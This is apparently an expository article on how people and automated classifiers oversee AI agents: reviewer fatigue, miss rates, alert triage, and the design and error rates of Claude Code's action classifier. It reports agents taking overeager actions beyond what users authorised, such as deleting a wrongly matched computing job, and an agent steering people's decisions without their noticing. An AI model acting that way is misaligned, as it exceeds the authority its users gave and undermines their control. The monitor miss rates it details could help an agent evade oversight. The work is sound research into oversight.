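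Automation bias is closely related. It leads to errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when someone follows the system's wrong advice. An agent reviewer makes the first kind by passing a harmful action because no warning appeared beside it, and the second by accepting an agent's false assurance that a deletion is safe. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The bias also affects decisions by teams, so adding a second person may not prevent it.

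Reviewers who check less are not always complacent. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left the evaluation to the AI in one situation, but in another stopped checking properly without noticing. These are self-reports, so they do not show how many errors people missed, but they do make it harder to diagnose complacency from behaviour. Reading less of a reliable agent's routine work may be the right choice, so calling a reviewer complacent requires knowing how much checking the task deserved.

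### Loss of skill

Vigilance and trust can change within a session, but skill fades over months or years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the system's current state. This leaves them least prepared when the system fails and they have to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who delegates programming to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing approaches and working out why something failed, which are skills they also need to judge the agent's code. A beginner may never acquire these skills, and even an experienced developer may rely too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. The reviewer also lacks the understanding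 of the task that they would have gained by doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that checking an agent requires slow, deliberate reasoning, while routine decisions encourage fast, automatic thinking, and that people do not easily switch between the two mid-task. After enough harmless approval prompts, a reviewer may stop paying close attention. The researchers also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder.

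They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise during a changing, multi-step task. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They answer a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, by pointing out that reviewers rarely read every detail and that explanations can mislead.

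The general mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in agent review is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other automation, research on chatbots and developers' own reports of losing focus. One of the studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would miss a harmful command. A direct test would measure the same reviewers' d′ on comparable actions before and after months of supervising agents.

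### What carries over to agent review

The strongest reason to doubt that reviewers of agents suffer a vigilance decrement comes from breast screening, where experts look for rare cancers. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that their performance mostly improved over a batch of cases. The study suggests that this differs from radar monitoring because the images stay in view, the readers set their own pace, and they may care more about finding disease than laboratory participants care about a clock hand. It also cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners working at their own pace, which found only limited evidence of a decrement. Broadbent had concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view.

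A person reviewing an agent's saved command is in a similar position to these readers. Someone watching a live log scroll past is closer to Mackworth's participants, because the signals are brief and the agent sets the pace. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better reason to distrust live monitoring than to distrust a queue of cases that the reviewer can take at their own pace.

It is less clear whether detection falls less when the material is text or numbers. Detection fell over time in Thomson's task with animal words, so reading does not in itself prevent the decline. But Gyles and colleagues found almost no change in the share of malicious cases people reported during a 12-minute task presented as cybersecurity monitoring. The 180 participants saw four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and judged whether together they indicated malicious activity. Between the first and last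 four minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but participants also became better at judging the readings. The session was short, though, and 20% of the cases were malicious, compared with 0.4% of actions in the running case. Gyles and colleagues describe earlier findings on such tasks as wildly inconsistent.

There is less reason to doubt the prevalence effect. It occurs in experts and with images that stay in view, so expertise and working at their own pace probably won't protect agent reviewers from it. Reviewers who set their own pace can also speed up as the harmless cases accumulate. However, the experiments involved searching pictures, and an overly broad permission is harder to recognise than a knife in a suitcase. A reviewer may look directly at the dangerous part of a command and not understand it. More time or knowledge would help with that, but bursts of obvious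 examples probably would not.

Complacency should carry over best to agent review when the reviewer has other work to do and the agent seldom fails. The effect could still differ in size, because reading a command takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, and an agent can explain itself persuasively. These experiments can't replace direct tests on agents' actions, including tests of whether people catch fewer problems as a session of approval prompts goes on.

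### Breaks, rotation and shorter sessions

The evidence that rest helps is clearest in tasks like Mackworth's, where a half-hour break fully restored detection. Much shorter breaks can also help. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock-like device while responding to flashes of light. People who worked without interruption detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly as time went on, but both effects were markedly smaller with a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

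In the running case, alternating half an hour of review with half an hour of rest would cut careful reviews from 130 a day to about 65, unless a second reviewer covered the gaps. Pausing for 30 seconds after every five minutes of work would cut them by only about 12. A break every five minutes would sometimes interrupt a three-minute case, so pausing after every second case would be more practical.

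It is unclear whether either schedule would help someone who reads cases at their own pace. If agent reviewers resemble the breast-screening readers, who mostly improved over a batch, very short sessions could do harm by ending before reviewers reach their best. An organisation could compare how much its reviewers catch early and late in a session before paying for more breaks. Breaks also don't change how rare problems are, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce the prevalence effect.

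Feedback reduced the decline in detection over time in Mackworth's experiments, and it was part of the only remedy that worked for missed rare targets in Wolfe's. People who review AI agents seldom get feedback, and they hear about their false alarms far more often than about their misses. Unless something offsets it, this imbalance would tend to make them more reluctant to object.

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shared shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, and rotation between different tasks or between work with and without AI, but they did not test these measures. A rested reviewer who no longer knows how to configure a database will still struggle to spot a dangerous setting. Only rotation into work without AI addresses this loss of skill, because it gives reviewers practice at the task they are judging.

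## What people catch when they review AI agents

Few researchers have measured how many errors people catch when they review agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks. Several studies from 2026 come closer to real use. In two controlled experiments with planted errors, people missed most of the errors.

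### A dangerous command among routine ones

When Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published an experiment comparing the check with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

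The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
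| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the tester or the check had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 instead of six. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a person who reviews only what a check allows may add less than their overall hit rate suggests.

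Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. This fits research on people keeping watch for long periods, but fatigue can explain only part of the result, since even testers early in a session missed about 83%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester would see it. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the drop would come from a difference in who was answering.

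### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands it considered clearly dangerous may be the kind it built the check to block. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constantly asking people to approve actions does not work. But he pointed out that the check would let 11% of the dangerous actions through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about resisting attacks.

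The testers were working in a disposable test environment, not on their own projects, and might have read commands more carefully if a bad one could have deleted their own work. On the other hand, swapped-in commands should be easier to notice than real harmful actions, because they need not fit what the agent was doing, while real harmful actions often look like a sensible next step. The hit rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

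The study also gives no human false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the testers' d′. If they refused 0.1% of harmless commands, their d′ would be about 2.0, which is respectable, and their problem would be an extremely strict criterion for refusing. If they refused 3%, d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, d′ would be zero, meaning they could not tell harmful commands from harmless ones. An organisation would respond differently in each case.

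*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev), by the creator of a browser game, analyses 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an imaginary agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but the miss rate for obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk, was only 11.7%. Players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Anthropic's testers were not warned and saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Most people can probably recognise a crude threat when they are looking for one, which suggests that many of the testers were not looking for threats.

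The comparison is rough because the people and commands differed, and the game's creator says it is not an academic study. Players also caught more partly because they objected more often. They blocked 45% of routine requests to delete a folder of build output. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

In the game, reading a command more carefully was not always enough to catch a harmful one. Players approved the most-missed command, "npm run analyze", 64.7% of the time. It runs a script stored in another file, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents, but a player who read only the command had almost no way to tell it was harmful.

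### What an approval rate can reveal

Anthropic argues that manual review becomes habitual, citing the fact that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts (in March, it reported 93%). Many users probably click through by reflex, as the experiment suggests, but an approval rate alone is weak evidence of that.

In the running example, 40 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A perfect reviewer who saw every action would approve 9,960 of them, or 99.6%. A reviewer who approved 97% would refuse 300, more than seven times the number of harmful actions. This reviewer looks too suspicious if judged by approval rate alone.

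The 300 refusals could include all 40 harmful actions or none of them, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but the false-alarm rate must be between 2.6% and 3.0%. When harmful actions are this rare, an approval rate measures how often people refuse harmless actions and is almost useless for estimating how often they catch harmful ones.

The same applies to changes in the approval rate over time. A rise from 93% to 97% means 400 fewer refusals per 10,000 actions, and in the running case at least 360 of those refusals would have been of harmless actions. People sometimes refuse harmless commands because they would rather do the job another way.

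An approval rate is more informative when errors are common. If 10% of actions were harmful, a reviewer who approved 97% of all actions would miss at least 70% of the harmful ones, because they refused only 3% of the total. An organisation with a rough idea of its base rate can use this calculation to spot reviewers who cannot be catching most errors, but not to show that a reviewer is doing well.

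Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the response to Claude's plans, which users reject 39% of the time. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since plans cover goals and approaches that the user understands, and they arrive less often than requests to run a command. But users may also reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature or uses the wrong library, so the gap between 39% and 3% reflects both closer attention and more frequent reasons to object. To separate the two, a researcher would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many people noticed.

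Users' settings are better evidence that many people don't think the prompts are worth answering. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts turned off. The 97% approval rate excludes all the actions that never triggered a prompt.

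### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. From accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, it took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model then scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

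Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for sessions using the automated check. A gap remained at every severity level. The experiment with paid testers could not measure harms from real work like these, but its results also favored the automated check.

However, users chose which mode to work in. Someone with access to a production database may have kept manual approval on because mistakes there do more damage, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, perhaps because blocked commands triggered extra flags, the rates would be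 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how often each mode led to a flag, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much harm either mode produces overall.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is compatible with the experiment, because an engineer who sees three prompts in a day, all about a system they run, is in a very different position from a tester on their fiftieth routine prompt. But the experiment did not test such engineers, so the advice rests on judgement.

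### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* followed interviews about delegation with a controlled experiment on how well people review finished code. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that failed the supplied tests in another two. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had planted these faults, called seeded errors, to see whether anyone caught them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

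Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed it. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 people fixed it. The average across six defects is therefore a poor predictor of how people would do on a seventh.

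The researchers traced how far each participant got. In the billing task, for example, a useful check would be to enter a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
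| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a check aimed at a specific risk. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many used checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases the defect was visible in the participant's own results, but they did not recognise it. Urging these people to be more suspicious would have done little, because most of those who failed had seen no evidence of a problem. In signal detection terms, this looks more like low d′ (difficulty telling defective code from correct code) than a strict criterion (reluctance to object). The study can't settle this, because it scored people on whether they fixed defects and does not report how often they objected to correct code.

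Participants also often did not realize they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. People also tended to report more thorough checking when they had spent longer than usual on a task. The thoroughness ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, because some people rate all of their work as thorough.

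Participants who recognised the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. This difference does not show that doubling review time would catch more errors, because the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the defect, and careful people may simply be slower. A study would need to assign review time at random to test whether extra time helps.

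Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

Performance improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their first results. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second half, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found more accurately. The improvement may have come from feedback, which also helped in the vigilance experiments, or from practice with the tasks.

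In the study's most quoted comparison, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that the effect fades after a single success. They call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people. Two more fixes in that group would have tripled its rate to 27%.

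The drop to 9% is too large to be explained only by alertness wearing off after a visible failure. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it about 40% of the time, so people whose extra alertness had worn off should have returned to roughly that rate. Something else must have contributed, possibly a few weaker programmers in a group of six. It would be premature to schedule reviews around this finding.

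Showing people every step doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors even when they had a detailed display of the agent's steps.

### Choices with no right answer

Many of an agent's decisions are judgment calls. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 professionals who analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know its preferences had been assigned.

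Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

These choices weren't misses, because both options were reasonable, so a test with seeded errors wouldn't detect the problem. A reviewer could catch every dangerous command and every bug and still let the agent decide most of the questions on which people might reasonably differ. The study had only 50 participants and one type of task, so the exact percentage may not apply elsewhere, but random assignment makes it hard to explain the result by anything other than the agent's influence.

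### Approving less and interrupting more

Outside experiments, people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee the agent but have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

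The figures fit that account and others too. People who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent at the next prompt. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may only reflect users gradually discovering a setting they preferred. The data also come almost entirely from programming, where people can test an agent's work more easily than in law or medicine.

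Like the number of approvals, the number of interruptions does not show how many were needed. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions probably fell because the agent improved, but the same fall could occur in a team that had stopped watching.

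Since Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, many new users no longer start by approving every action. The agent starts with roughly as much freedom as other users granted after hundreds of sessions, but these new users haven't watched it work for that long. It is unknown whether they will interrupt it as effectively as those other users.

### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the longest record of what happens to review in a single organisation, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 a month to 44, and AI had written about 90% of them.

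The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with a fixed capacity for engaged review, with the extra work receiving a quick approval or no human review. The evidence is indirect, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer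 to get from first human review to merging, so reviewers didn't approve them more readily than other code.

Despite all this, the share of changes that undid earlier ones, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems don't show up as reverts.

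A flat revert rate is especially weak evidence about review. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and some faults will take longer to surface if fewer people read the code. Automated review also expanded while human review shrank, so the company's figures cannot show what would have happened if people had stopped reviewing and nothing had replaced them. Human review may have been catching little that mattered, or automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people would otherwise have found.

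Review has also thinned beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written per thousand lines of all code in early 2024. For code without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. The second group probably includes some AI-written code that the researchers could not identify. Even so, comments fell in both groups, which suggests that reviewers have too much to read rather than that they place special trust in AI.

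## Sorting actions before a person sees them

Security teams had more warnings than they could read long before anyone supervised AI agents. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software raises an alert when activity matches a rule for suspicious behaviour, and analysts decide which alerts are real. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, during which 11 attacks succeeded. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is a fortieth of the 0.4% base rate in the running case.

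### False alarms with real causes

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers rather than at random, so the figures show how much analysts' experience varies but not what is typical of the industry.

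Detection worked correctly in most of these false alarms. The interviewees distinguished "benign triggers", where a rule matches what it should but the activity is legitimate, from alarms with no security event behind them. One analyst had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off because real attacks use the same words. At another centre, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool, which the networking team sitting next to them had not mentioned.

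A screen for agent actions will have the same problem. Deleting a folder may be routine in one project and disastrous in another, so the screen needs information about what the folder contains and what the user asked for, which a better detector of deletions would not provide.

A real alarm also achieves little if the person who receives it has stopped believing alarms. In 2013, software at the American retailer Target detected malware that attackers had installed to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms are common and responding to them automatically could disrupt the business.

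Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they raise many doubtful alarms with customers because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The person who configures the filter for an agent's actions may also have an incentive to escalate too much, because someone else spends the time reviewing the unnecessary escalations.

### How security teams shorten the queue

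Security teams usually suppress alerts that are almost certainly harmless, merge related ones, add context, rank the rest and route each case to someone who can handle it. Ndichu and colleagues group 87 core studies by similar stages. They note that a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues instead groups the field by how people and machines share the work, with categories for automation, augmentation and collaboration. Little of the evidence comes from working security centres, so many of the reported gains may shrink in practice.

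Suppression saves the most time and carries the most risk, since nobody looks at a suppressed alert. Ndichu and colleagues say that designers should suppress as many alerts as possible while keeping missed attacks within a fixed limit, rather than aim for accuracy. In working systems, that limit is typically under 2%. Overloaded analysts often use cruder methods, such as a blanket rule that hides a whole category of alerts.

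Merging can save almost as much time without hiding anything. DeepCASE groups alerts that occur in similar circumstances, so that analysts judge each group instead of each alert. This reduced their workload by about 90% in its published test. Merging can also reveal an attack that no single alert would, such as one involving a suspicious email, an odd login and a large file transfer. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) therefore puts every alert into context before anyone decides whether it matters, rather than filtering some out at the start.

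In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how much context helps an automated check. They gave language models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". In their workflow, a model chose searches to run on the surrounding logs, summarised the results, and then either asked for another round of searching or judged the alert malicious, benign or uncertain. The same models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it. The test used two half-hour periods from one web server, one with an attack and one without, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle less familiar cases.

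The simplest way to rank alerts is by the severity level that each detection rule's writer assigned. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with scores that also reflect how many alerts occurred close together, how varied they were, how rare their type was and how irregular their timing was. Across eight datasets, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.72 for severity alone and 0.92 for the combined score. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a random order would score 0.5.

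The gap matters a great deal when reviewers have little time. Suppose that scores for agent actions had these two values and followed bell curves of equal spread. In the running case, the 130 highest-ranked actions would include about three of the 40 harmful ones with the weaker score and about 15 with the stronger, so even the stronger score would leave most of the harmful actions below the reviewer's cut-off. Agent actions may be harder or easier to rank than security alerts, and four of the five environments that Uetz and colleagues used were test networks.

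### Repeated reminders in clinics

Medical software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of vaccines, screening tests and other recommended care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The median clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

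Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, so a clinician who got three more per visit than a colleague would accept them at about a third of the colleague's rate. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so the drop in acceptance apparently came from the reminders rather than from how busy the clinicians were.

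Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to a reminder, in which case acceptance should peak soon after the reminder is introduced and then decline. They followed six new reminders and found no such decline. Cutting repeats may therefore work better than changing a warning's colour or wording to make it seem new. However, the study compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and did not assign those numbers at random. Rejecting a reminder is also not necessarily a mistake, since ignoring the fifth copy of a message can be sensible.

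Whether people heed an alert also depends on its timing and relevance. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists remedies that hospitals have tried, including different tiers of alert, a written reason for overriding a severe one, and software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. Studies at single sites have shown that each is feasible. The third is risky because software that learns from a tired prescriber would hide useful warnings along with useless ones.

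An agent that asks 20 times to run the same test command creates the same repetition. The reviewer could approve that command once for the rest of the session, provided the permission is much narrower than the rules that let any Python program run.

### A procedure for agent actions

Experience in security teams and clinics suggests sorting agent actions by the effects they could have before estimating how likely each is to be wrong. The table shows one workable way to do this.

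| Treatment | Typical actions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Reading project files, searching code | They change nothing |
| Allow, and review later if needed | Editing files under version control | Someone can restore the earlier version |
| Forbid | A short list, such as recursive deletion | They are rarely necessary and the damage can be severe |
| Score | Other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services | The danger depends on the context |
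| Escalate | Messages sent in a person's name, changes to live systems | They need a person's authority or knowledge |

If an action matches more than one row, the stricter treatment should apply. Otherwise a general permission to run shell commands could override the ban on recursive deletion.

The forbidden list should stay short because a fixed rule cannot take context into account, as the furniture seller's alarms showed. Engineers at Nuro ban recursive deletion and a few other dangerous commands and leave the rest to an automated check, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three customers. Before that check existed, one engineer there built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. In the running case, sending the other 10% to the reviewer would mean 1,000 actions a day, almost eight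 times what the reviewer can examine with care.

Some decisions need a person even when an automated check has high confidence, because they depend on someone's authority. At Garner Health, the head of platform engineering set the check not to approve emails or chat messages, even accurate ones, because he does not want an agent to speak to others on his behalf.

Other decisions depend on facts missing from the agent's record. Anthropic describes an agent whose user said "cancel my job". The agent found the most similarly named job on a computing cluster and tried to delete it. The user could have immediately said whether it was the right job, while a model could reason about the name for a long time without finding out. Such cases should go to whoever has the missing fact, who may not be the agent's usual reviewer.

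An organisation can move actions between rows as it learns more. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, without counting its record in other classes. A long record of good file edits is not evidence of how an agent handles payments. Jarmak also keeps a minimum set of approvals in place, however successful the agent has been.

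### Why the size of the harm counts

A screen that ranks actions only by their chance of being wrong will fill the queue with trivial mistakes. An action's expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. Suppose a screen estimates a 20% chance that an edit to a draft is wrong and a 1% chance that an email to 5,000 customers is wrong. If correcting the draft takes two minutes and a bad email causes the equivalent of 2,000 minutes of work, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes for the edit and 20 minutes for the email.

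In the running example, a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing the draft could not save enough to justify that time, even though the draft is 20 times as likely as the email to be wrong. Reviewing the email would be worthwhile even if the reviewer would catch an error in it only half the time.

The harm from a mistaken action depends partly on whether someone can undo it. If they can, the harm is limited to the time spent on the repair and any damage done before anyone notices, so an action is safely reversible only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time. Reversibility also depends more on the setting than on the command. For example, a deleted file can be recovered only if version control or a backup holds a copy. A screen that classifies commands by name alone will get many of these cases wrong.

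*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for medicine. AI agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist pass difficult cases upwards and sometimes request a human clinician. They often made these requests when they were very confident. Most requests made with confidence above 0.90 concerned cases that the system had rated as high or critical risk. A rule that escalated only uncertain cases would have left these requests out, although the risk ratings do not prove that each request was worthwhile.

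People will rarely know exactly how much harm a mistake would do. Sorting actions into three or four levels of harm, each about ten times as bad as the last, would still keep minor edits from crowding out actions that could destroy data.

### Claude Code's automatic mode

The automated check that became Claude Code's default in August 2026 follows much of this procedure. Reading and searching pass without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project. When it starts, it suspends users' broadest permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. A model called the classifier then checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

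Anthropic gives the classifier more than twenty default rules on what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Users can add exceptions and describe which code repositories and services they trust. These additions give the classifier some of the local knowledge whose absence causes many false alarms in security centres.

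The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The slow check therefore runs on only a small share of actions.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. Including the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

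Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False-alarm rate | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. It cannot catch anything the first stage missed, because it checks only the actions the first stage flagged. In the running case, it would prevent about 807 false alarms a day and let through about four more harmful actions a day. That is roughly 190 false alarms avoided for each extra miss, so the second stage would be worth having if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 1,000.

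The 17% figure is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. The later 89% result came from planted commands that were clearly dangerous, so it does not show that the classifier has improved on subtle cases. The figures in the table date from March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer versions may do better or worse.

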